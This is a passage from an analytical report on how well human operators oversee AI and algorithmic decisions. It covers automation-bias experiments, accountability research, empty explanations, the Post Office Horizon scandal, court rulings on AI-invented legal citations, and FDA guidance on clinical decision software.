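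Wrong suggestions reduced the caseworkers' accuracy most on easy questions, from 75 per cent without a suggestion to about 30 per cent with a wrong one. Only four easy questions came with a wrong suggestion, but accuracy also fell on medium questions, from 54 to 22 per cent, and on hard ones, from 22 to 13 per cent.

The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was close to zero (0.04). Whether the chatbot was good or bad, they said they followed about 70 per cent of its suggestions. Years of experience were only weakly related to how well they did. They also rejected good advice, answering only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly even with a chatbot that was always right. Following the suggestions more often would generally have raised their scores, because even the worst chatbot was about as accurate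 as caseworkers on their own, but it would not have helped them notice the wrong suggestions.

In a dermatology experiment reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, but a particular kind of evidence misled them. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65 per cent of the time.

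That average combines two very different rates. When the physicians thought that none of the sources supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and physicians who had already changed their minds may have read the sources more generously. Still, the result adds a condition to the Theta experiment's finding that sources help people reject wrong answers: the reader must be able to see that the sources don't support the answer.

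Lawyers have described the same problem. One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had asked legal research tools questions such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The tools often gave a reasonable-sounding answer and cited a real case, but the case did not say what the answer claimed. A lawyer can check that a case exists by searching for it, but she has to read it to know whether the tool has described it correctly.

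Experience helps operators somewhat when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent. In a much smaller study, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that trainees never got the diagnosis right when the software was wrong, while fully trained clinicians did so two thirds of the time, though that comparison rests on a handful of decisions.

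Some professionals catch most errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of the model's responses. A cardiologist overseeing the model usually identified them. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 assessments with a model's help. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of these, and only 12 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an error.

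These specialists examined the evidence themselves, as the caseworker does when she opens the bank statements, but a loan officer has no equivalent of a pathology slide to examine. The pathology model was also wrong in only about one in 44 cases, so the total harm would have been low even if the pathologists had checked its output poorly.

People may eventually monitor an AI system less carefully if it rarely makes mistakes. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* describes an earlier experiment on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI system, but with a better one they did worse than inexperienced recruiters. A bank that buys a more accurate model will probably make fewer mistakes overall, but its officers may become worse at noticing the ones that remain.

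### What does training do?

A general course on AI does not seem to solve the problem. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI literacy diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did. The researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, which scored significantly lower than the group with error-free suggestions.

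Every physician in the trial had taken the 20-hour course, so it may have helped a little, but it did not make them safe. Most banks will probably offer their loan officers far less training under the AI Act's literacy duty.

Changing how people work with the output may do more. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students accepted 62 per cent of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations when they used it freely, and 40 per cent when the task included a step for reflection. They still often followed the correct recommendations, so they had not simply become more suspicious. But the participants were students rather than operators, and 40 per cent is still a high error rate.

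Practice on closed cases seems more promising. An officer could decide each case first, then see the model's score, and then learn what happened. This would give her the correction that Chromik and colleagues' participants found so useful, and the bank could choose cases that include enough of the model's errors. If she saw the scores first and only followed them, she could repeat the mistake of the physicians with the invented drug. The bank would also have to find cases other than its own past loans, since those include nobody it refused.

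There is little direct evidence that any particular training programme works. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban conclude that it is not yet clear what training for overseers should look like, and advise agencies to monitor whether theirs works. Operators also need to use a tool regularly to learn how it tends to behave, and they may not keep using it. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that usage tended to decline during a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles.

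### Aspirin, lithium and loans

An operator can know how well a model has performed without knowing how it works. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors are often in this position with the treatments they prescribe. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) recounts that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and nobody is certain why it works. Doctors are justified in using such drugs because trials show that the drugs help.

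London adds that relying on a convincing theory can do harm. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer by removing as much of the breast as possible, because a theory of how the disease returned seemed to require it. Trials later showed that the theory was false. On this view, what matters is careful testing of a model on the exact task it will perform, and a general preference for simpler but less accurate models would be "a lethal prejudice". *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which opposes straightforward use of black-box models by physicians, presents London's point as the best objection to its own position.

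One reply is that a drug trial's results are more likely to hold in new settings than a model's. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable and found no consensus. They cite a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during its development, but when a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting left many of the images ungradable. Blackman and Veerapen answer that this is a problem with the data and the testing, and that a clinician can look for it by comparing her patient with the people in the training data. That seems right, and an operator could make the same comparison if somebody gave her a description of those people.

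Hatherley and colleagues object that results for patients depend on how doctors respond to a model, not only on its accuracy. The experiments with caseworkers and dermatologists support this. They also suggest that a less accurate model that doctors can interpret may sometimes benefit patients more. The evidence for this is weaker, since in some experiments people who could see the formula for apartment prices were worse at correcting its mistakes. Testing the model and its users together would be safer, in keeping with London's own emphasis on trials.

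For an affected person, the most important objection is that a model's accuracy across a population does not explain his own result. An honest claimant can learn that about 73 of every 100 flagged claims are honest without knowing what in his claim caused the flag or whether he could correct it. Blackman and Veerapen quote one reply that makes a similar point about lithium. A doctor may not know how the drug works, but she knows which facts about the patient led her to prescribe it. If she follows an opaque model, she may not know which facts led to the prescription.

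*“Just” accuracy?* argues that when AI helps to allocate medical resources, accuracy is not enough, because a fair procedure requires an explanation. Deciding who gets a loan, job or benefit is more like allocating medical resources than like prescribing aspirin or lithium. A patient whose lithium isn't working can say so, and the doctor can try something else. An applicant who is refused a loan can't show that he would have repaid it, so he has to challenge the reasons for the refusal, and he can't get those from the model's error rate.

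## Does a duty to explain improve decisions or create false assurance?

People who know they will have to explain a decision may make it more carefully. A loan officer who expects the applicant to ask for reasons might reread his file before she follows the score, which would benefit him even if he never asked. But explanations can create false assurance, which is confidence that people understand and control a decision when they don't. The applicant, the officer's manager and a regulator might each take a well-written letter as a sign that somebody at the bank knew why the score was high.

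Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments, most without AI, on whether a duty to explain improves decisions. The evidence that it creates false assurance is more uneven. Experiments support some steps in the argument, a few well-documented cases support others, and the rest are supported only by reasoning.

### When does expecting to explain help?

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment and university tuition. They told some participants that their answers were anonymous, and the others that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Some people wrote down their thoughts before taking a position and some afterwards.

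The researchers then scored the thoughts for complexity on a seven-point scale. Someone who saw only one side of capital punishment got a 1. Someone who felt that some crimes deserved death but worried about executing an innocent person got a 3.

| Had to justify opinions to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
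| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability made people think in more complex ways only if they had not yet taken a position and did not know what their audience thought. People who knew they would talk to a liberal or a conservative tended to move their opinions towards that person's instead. Once people had taken a position, accountability made their thinking simpler, because they concentrated on reasons why they were right. These people had known about the conversation before they took a position, so an early warning was not enough to make their later thinking self-critical.

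The experiment measured how people thought, not whether they reached good conclusions, and even the highest average was only about 2 out of 7. But other experiments have measured errors. In a 1999 review of the research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also know the subject, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people decided than in how things turned out.

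Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list experiments in which accountability made people better at judging how confident to be, and others in which it made them stick with failing investments or pay more attention to irrelevant details. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, which covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016, is more positive and reports many desirable effects on individual decisions. The most common effect is that people take longer to decide, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they decide better.

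A loan officer's job meets some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. She knows before she opens a file that a refused applicant may want an explanation. But if she sees the model's score first, she may decide before thinking about the reasons. She can also guess what her audience wants to hear. The applicant wants the loan, and her manager may want officers to follow the model the bank paid for. Neither is likely to know enough about the model to notice if she describes it wrongly.

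The few experiments with professionals have found both benefits and harms from accountability. Accountable Governance, a research site at Utrecht University, describes one in which accountability helped professional regulators remember information correctly and stopped them from giving too much weight to whatever they had read last. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff at advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over accurate information.

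Experiments have not always supported Lerner and Tetlock's preference for judging people on how they decide rather than on their results. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine laboratory experiments with 1,080 participants and found no overall difference between the two. Judging the process worked better in the three experiments with simple tasks, and judging results in the six with complex tasks, although the findings varied widely within both groups. Lending is hard to classify because the paper counted predicting how job applicants would do at orderly work as simple, but predicting how they would do at abstract thinking as complex.

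Judging loan officers by results would be difficult anyway. The bank sees only the defaults, so an officer could improve her record by refusing more people. Tetlock and Mellers give a similar example from the food company Heinz, whose managers earned bonuses for yearly earnings growth. The managers produced steady growth by changing shipment dates and paying early for services, at a cost to the company.

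### Accountability and automation bias

None of this research shows that an officer who expects to explain herself will catch a wrong score. Some experiments have tested this more directly, beginning with flight simulator studies in the 1990s.

In *Automation*, Skitka describes how easily people follow a faulty aid. Eighty students did simulated flying tasks, half of them with a computer that gave them instructions. They knew that the computer could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. On average, students with the computer followed it on 3.92 of the six occasions when it contradicted the gauges. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid was still worth having, because students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of all 100 events, compared with about 84 for the others.

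Accountability seems to reduce automation bias errors among students, but the result for professionals was weaker. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) proposed accountability as a remedy. In 2000 the same group reported that students made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling airline pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference to how they flew. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

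*Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job candidates with an AI system, compared two simple warnings. People checked more of the information behind the system's recommendations when told that it could make mistakes, but not when told that they were responsible for the decision. Being told you are responsible is weaker than expecting to justify yourself to someone, so this result does not rule out a benefit from a duty to explain. But it suggests that a recruiter would gain more from a description of the system's typical mistakes than from a reminder that the decision is hers.

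*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that raising the stakes could make people better or worse at deciding when to follow AI advice, depending on the conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work.

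Some American agencies require staff to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval whenever they override an algorithm. If a bank made its loan officer write a paragraph to disagree with the score but let her agree with one click, the duty to explain would give her a reason to follow the score, even if nobody intended that.

Operators may also prefer not to know the reasons behind an AI output. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports an experiment in which people acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to find out why an AI system had rated one borrower as riskier than another. An officer who hasn't seen the reason can't be uncomfortable about it. Requiring officers to give applicants a reason would at least make them look at one, which is a modest point in favour of explanation duties.

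Most of the evidence that accountability reduces automation bias is old, and the best of it comes from students in simulators. A registered trial, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is testing whether people rely less on an AI forecast when they are accountable for its errors. It is due to run until December 2027.

### Reasons written after the decision

Most duties to explain apply after someone has made a decision. For example, a loan officer refuses an application, the applicant asks why, and the officer writes a letter giving the reasons. By then the officer has committed to the refusal, and in Tetlock and colleagues' experiment, accountability made people more one-sided when it came after they had committed themselves.

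People can also sincerely explain a decision they did not make. In an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, 120 people looked at pairs of photos, chose the more attractive face and explained their choice. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photo they had rejected. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually explained why they had preferred the face in their hand.

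A loan decision matters more than a choice between two photographs, and a loan officer would surely notice if someone turned her refusal into an approval. But she might not notice how much the score had influenced her. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and others to give more weight to risk in simulated cases. According to Green, people often don't realise that an algorithm has changed how they decide.

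In the Wisconsin criminal case *State v. Loomis*, Eric Loomis objected that the trial court had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, when it sentenced him. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to use the tool as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld his sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

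Green points out a contradiction in this. Scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use scores if they may only support sentences that judges would have reached anyway. It is also impossible to check a judge's statement that a score made no difference, or an officer's statement that she reached her own view of an application.

### Standard wording and empty reasons

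An office that writes many explanations will reuse its sentences. This can be honest, because a bank should give the same explanation to applicants it refused for the same reason. But it is misleading when the refusals had different causes. "Your debts are too high for your income" might be right for one applicant and wrong for the next, whose score came mostly from his postcode, and neither could tell from his own letter. The Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract noticed a problem only because her explanation contradicted the refusal.

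In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a system that flagged claims when a test was not on its list of accepted tests for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then rejected the flagged claims in batches, on medical grounds, without opening the patients' files. They rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system helped it pay doctors faster. Some of the refusals may well have been correct, but a doctor's approval of a refusal did not mean that the doctor had considered the patient. One company's practice doesn't show how common this is, but any office that works through a queue of cases using template responses could do the same.

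Such wording would do less harm if readers noticed that it was empty, but an experiment suggests that they often don't. In 1978 Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published a study of 120 people at a university photocopier in New York. Just as each person was about to start copying, someone asked to go first. The request came with no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), or words that only sounded like a reason ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the person asking had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if they had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

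| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when it was large. Each group had only 15 to 25 people, and later researchers have disputed whether participants ignored what the reason said.

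The difference between the two columns matters for explanation duties. An applicant refused a mortgage has a lot at stake, so he may well notice that the letter contains no real explanation. A manager who skims two hundred such letters has much less at stake in each one. If the result carries over, empty explanations would be more likely to satisfy people who supervise decisions than those harmed by them.

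In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea on software. Thirty people tried a prototype that recommended meals with no explanations, real explanations, or "placebic" ones, which had the form of an explanation but no useful content. People trusted the recommendations about equally with placebic and real explanations. With roughly ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and participants had little to lose from a bad recommendation. But Green cites other work in which explanations with no basis in how an algorithm worked still made people trust it more. Experiments therefore show that an empty explanation can reassure its reader, but not how often this happens when the reader has lost a loan or a benefit.

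### Counting explanations

Managers and regulators rarely have time to check whether each explanation is true, but they can more easily check that it exists. A bank might report that its officers explained every refusal within thirty days, and a regulator might take this as evidence that the bank has its scoring system under control.

Tetlock and Mellers describe this as a general danger of judging people by their procedures. Critics of that approach worry that it becomes a ritual in which an organisation pretends to be rigorous to deflect awkward questions, and its staff put their effort into looking careful. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, applies the worry to AI in government and asks whether explanations help officials judge an output or serve mainly as a "compliance ritual". Spatola's concern, like that of the critics, is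 an argument about what could go wrong.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on a related practice, keeping records about algorithmic systems. The title refers to the way people and organisations rearrange their work around what gets recorded. In one of the paper's examples, employers began to track office attendance by entry card. Some employees came in, tapped their cards and left, and Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours.

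They then surveyed 100 people who worked with algorithmic systems in 21 countries. Fifty-eight said that keeping records had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the changes were positive. Some described colleagues who had become more careful about documenting their work. But 23 said that employees had resisted or tried to evade the record-keeping. One described people who altered large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

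This last report is alarming, but it comes from one respondent. The favourable answers are also only opinions, and the people who gave them mostly had five years' experience or less and may have helped keep the records. The survey shows that records can improve work as well as distort it, but it does not measure how often a complete set of records hides a badly controlled system. Nobody seems to have tested whether regulators become less watchful when they receive more explanations, so this step towards false assurance is supported mostly by argument.

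### Green's two claims about human oversight

The most detailed argument that safeguards can backfire is about human oversight, a broader requirement than explanation. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other official documents on the use of algorithms in government. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine. Fourteen stressed that officials should keep their discretion. Seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, and several of these also called for explanations to help the person understand how the algorithm works.

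Green first claims that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. Police in London judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention, and they tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The experiments with reviews and apartment prices showed that explanations have not solved the problem. Green also thinks the task is unreasonable, because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff do and then ask the same staff to notice when the algorithms are wrong.

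There is good evidence on the other side, some of which Green acknowledges. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm helps child welfare workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made it display some wrong scores, and the workers were less likely to follow these than the correct ones. They had other information about the families to check the scores against, like a caseworker who opens a claimant's bank statements. This is only one office, but its staff were doing their real jobs, unlike the participants in most of the experiments.

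*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites Vaccaro and colleagues' broader analysis of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination fell furthest short where the AI was better than the people, but it beat both where the people were better. This supports Green's view on credit scoring if the model predicts better than the officer. But Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people generally did better with AI than without it, so the result is not an argument for removing either one. The evidence supports the claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms, but not the stronger claim that they cannot oversee them at all.

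The second claim is that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems by giving the public and officials a false sense of security. Green gives the example of Austria's public employment service, which used an algorithm to help decide what support to offer job seekers. The service praised the algorithm for its objectivity and precision, but when critics objected, it described the output as only a second opinion for staff to review. In *Loomis*, the court similarly listed worries about COMPAS and then relied on judges' discretion to deal with them.

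These examples show that institutions defend doubtful systems by pointing to the people who oversee them, but not that the institutions would otherwise have given the systems up or that the policy made anyone feel safer. Establishing either would require comparing similar agencies with and without such rules. Courts can close some of the gaps. After Green's article appeared, the SCHUFA ruling made it harder for lenders to escape the law by adding an employee at the end of an automated process.

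Wilson and colleagues define "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, as the use of phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look safe to the public without saying what the human does. They trace "human in the loop" to control engineering, where the loop is literal. A person supervising a robot receives information from its sensors and sends instructions back. A loan officer who approves or refuses an application is not in such a loop, because her decision does not feed back to correct the model.

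The researchers recommend asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. Both questions are useful, and they apply equally well to a bank that advertises "explained" decisions. But the paper has no data on how often organisations use the phrase misleadingly or whether it reassures anybody. The researchers plan to study this through surveys and by watching people at work.

### Who takes the blame?

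Putting a person between a model and a decision also gives people someone to blame. Besides Three Mile Island, Elish's article on moral crumple zones discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, put the aircraft into a stall. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes, but Elish argues that the automation had helped to create the conditions for them, partly by leaving pilots with little practice at manual flying.

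Green describes a more recent case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because a face recognition system had falsely matched him. The companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. But the chief had said that the system was wrong about 96 per cent of the time, and the detective had not made the decision to use it. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues more generally that human reviewers get responsibility without power.

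The Detroit detective should not have relied on a match alone and deserved criticism for it, whoever bought the system. Elish and Green object that the inquiry into responsibility stopped with the detective. They chose their cases to illustrate this pattern, so the cases can't establish how often it occurs. An experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2020 gives some independent support. Participants read about crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of the car. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that one, but when both had, they blamed the machine less.

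An explanation duty could make this worse for operators. If the loan officer signs a letter saying that she reviewed the score and agreed with it, and the score turns out to be discriminatory, the bank could use the letter to blame her. This danger follows from the cases, but no one has measured it. Blame for a system's errors can go as far as prosecution. In a scandal that involved no AI, the British Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches over shortfalls that faulty accounting software had wrongly reported.

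### The Post Office and Horizon

From 1999 the Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters, who often kept a shop in the same building, ran most of the branches. They counted their cash and stock, and Horizon calculated how much they should have. If the count was lower, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference.

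Subpostmasters could not inspect the Horizon software, and they often could not see enough of the data to trace a shortfall. They had to declare their accounts regularly, and Horizon had no button for disputing a figure. They could ring a helpline, but many remember being told that nobody else had the problem. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, rang about a shortfall of roughly £2,000 and followed the instructions, and the shortfall doubled. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting, having signed off figures she could not explain, and the Post Office dropped a charge of theft. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

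Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data. In December 2019 the High Court found that the system had contained bugs that could cause shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, the company that supplied it, could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions.

Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, led a public inquiry and published the first volume of its report in July 2025. He found that senior people at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could produce errors. The Post Office still maintained that its data were always accurate. Williams also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened.

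This case includes several of the steps described above. The people who had to account for the figures were the least able to explain them. The helpline gave different callers the same false reassurance. Subpostmasters had to submit signed accounts to keep trading, and those accounts became evidence that the figures were right or that the signer was dishonest.

Unlike the participants in the psychologists' experiments, many subpostmasters did not overestimate how well they understood Horizon. They said they couldn't explain the shortfalls, and the Post Office held it against them. Managers, prosecutors and courts were the ones with false assurance. Training these subpostmasters to recognise the limits of their understanding would not have helped, because they already did.

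The comparison with AI has limits. Horizon was an accounting system, so an engineer with the right records could in principle have found the cause of each false shortfall, but a neural network's credit score may have no comparable cause to find. The Post Office also brought most of the prosecutions itself and broke existing rules by failing to disclose what it knew about the faults. The case gives little reason to oppose explanation itself, because subpostmasters were asking for explanations, and many of the prosecutions could not have gone ahead if the Post Office and Fujitsu had been obliged to say how each shortfall arose.

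The law of evidence made it harder for defendants to get that explanation. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished this rule because lawyers considered it impractical, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works properly unless there is evidence otherwise. A subpostmaster therefore had to find evidence of a fault in a system that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could examine. The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change it.

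## Which duties could ordinary operators meet?

The subpostmasters had to account for figures that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could investigate. A fairer duty would cover only what people can know or check. The table lists five ways to design such a duty, some of which already exist for other kinds of work.

| Duty | Who bears most of the burden | What they must know | How someone could check |
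|---|---|---|---|
| The operator states the output's role and her own reasons, and the provider answers for the model | Provider | How the model behaves; the operator needs to know only her own reasons | Compare her reasons with notes she made before she saw the output |
| The operator verifies the output and need not explain where it came from | Operator | What a correct output looks like and where to look it up | Repeat the check |
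| The product must let its user review the basis of its advice | Provider | What its users can understand | Inspect the product and try it out on users |
| The operator must pass a test before relying on the system | Deployer, which pays, and the operators who take the test | How to recognise the system's errors | Look at the results and repeat the test |
| The deployer may not use a system for a decision if nobody can adequately explain its outputs | Deployer and provider | Whether anyone can explain the outputs | Ask for explanations and test them on the model |

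These duties differ in what the applicant learns, but none requires a loan officer to explain how a neural network computes a score.

### The officer's own reasons

The officer could easily give her own reasons and say what part the score played, but she may not know how much it influenced her. She would have a better idea if she wrote down her view of the application before seeing the score. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI systems that write and test software, recommends this for human reviewers and suggests tracking how often they do it and how often they then disagree with the machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that auditors should examine a sample of the agreements and that reviewers should give a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, which would make following the score take as much writing as rejecting it.

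With such a note on file, the officer could truthfully write: "Before I saw the system's score, I had noted that you missed a payment last year and are still repaying a second loan, and I was undecided. The score was above the level at which I usually refuse, so I refused. I don't know why it was so high. The company that supplies the system has to answer that, and the bank will pass on your question."

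The danger is that everyone refers the applicant to someone else. The officer refers him to the provider, which may have built its system on another company's model. Punzi and colleagues explain that the AI Act still makes the provider of the finished system responsible for the system's compliance, even though it depends on the other company for technical information. The provider therefore has to answer, but may not be able to. A law could at least make the bank the applicant's only point of contact, and require it to decide again without the score if no answer arrives in time.

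### Lawyers who file invented cases

Courts require lawyers to check AI-written citations before filing them, but not to explain why the software produced them. A leading ruling is *Lnu v. Blanche*, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued on 3 June 2026. Two immigration lawyers were responsible for briefs that cited two nonexistent cases, attributed quotations to the wrong cases and badly misdescribed real ones. Law graduates who were not yet licensed had written the briefs. The firm said it prohibited AI, and the two lawyers did not normally check the citations.

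The court held that lawyers break the rules "at the point of signing and filing", whoever or whatever produced the draft, so it did not punish these lawyers for using AI. By signing a brief, a lawyer tells the court that they have reviewed it. They must therefore read every authority it cites and make sure that each one is real and supports the argument.

The ruling does include a small duty to explain. A lawyer who discovers such an error must immediately tell the court and explain how it happened, which here meant admitting that AI had invented the cases. The two lawyers blamed typing errors instead. One of them told the court three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded minutes later that someone might have. The court wrote that "candor requires admissions of uncertainty". It imposed penalties that included fines and a six-month suspension from practising before it, and said that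 an honest correction might have led to a lighter punishment.

This duty is easy to check, because anyone can look up a case. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), another federal appeals court listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief. The lawyer blamed summaries on legal websites, so the court searched the summaries of the cases she had cited and found none of the quotations. It fined her $2,500. The court had earlier considered making lawyers certify that a person had checked any AI-written text, but decided that existing rules already required accuracy.

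The duty has not stopped lawyers from filing such material. Elrod cites a database that had recorded 239 American cases of it by February 2026. In *Lnu*, the government's lawyers did not point out the invented cases in their reply. According to the ABA Journal, courts have begun to criticise lawyers who miss an opponent's fake citations.

A loan officer could take on a similar duty for the facts behind a score by comparing the income, debts and repayment record on her screen with the applicant's documents. She can't verify the score itself, because it predicts whether the applicant will repay. She could write: "I checked the facts the system used against your documents. It had your salary from two years ago, so I corrected that and ran the score again. The new score was still above our limit. I can't check the system's prediction of whether you would repay."

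Lack of time is the main obstacle. An officer who handles forty applications in an eight-hour day has twelve minutes for each. If checking the documents takes ten, she has two minutes left to decide and write the letter. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for systems built on language models, reports repeated warnings that review becomes a formality when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent enough.

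Being rushed does not excuse a lawyer from the duty, though it may affect the penalty. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules but fined only two. The third said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility.

Officers do not set their own workload, so a verification duty should also apply to the people who set it. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports a precedent in which a federal judge fined a California lawyer mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed invented citations.

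### Software that shows its basis

American health law places a duty of this kind on software makers. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals, including nurses, from regulation as a medical device. One of the four conditions for exemption is that the software is meant to let users independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance dated 29 January that replaced a version from earlier that month. Software that fails the condition is not banned, but the FDA treats it as a device.

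FDA recommends that developers give users the following, much of it in plain language:

- what the software is for, and for which users and patients;
- which information it needs, and why that information matters;
- how the developer built and tested it, on what data and with what results, including any groups for which it is untested or unreliable;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data.

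Developers should provide this background however complex the software is, even if it is proprietary. Most of it concerns the evidence for relying on the software, so a developer could provide it even for a neural network. FDA also thinks it helps users to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, which would be harder to provide. In one of its examples, software suggests treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in practice guidelines.

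KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) explains that FDA now lets software give a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the clinician can still review the reasoning. But software for urgent decisions does not meet the review condition, because FDA thinks users are unlikely to have time for a review.

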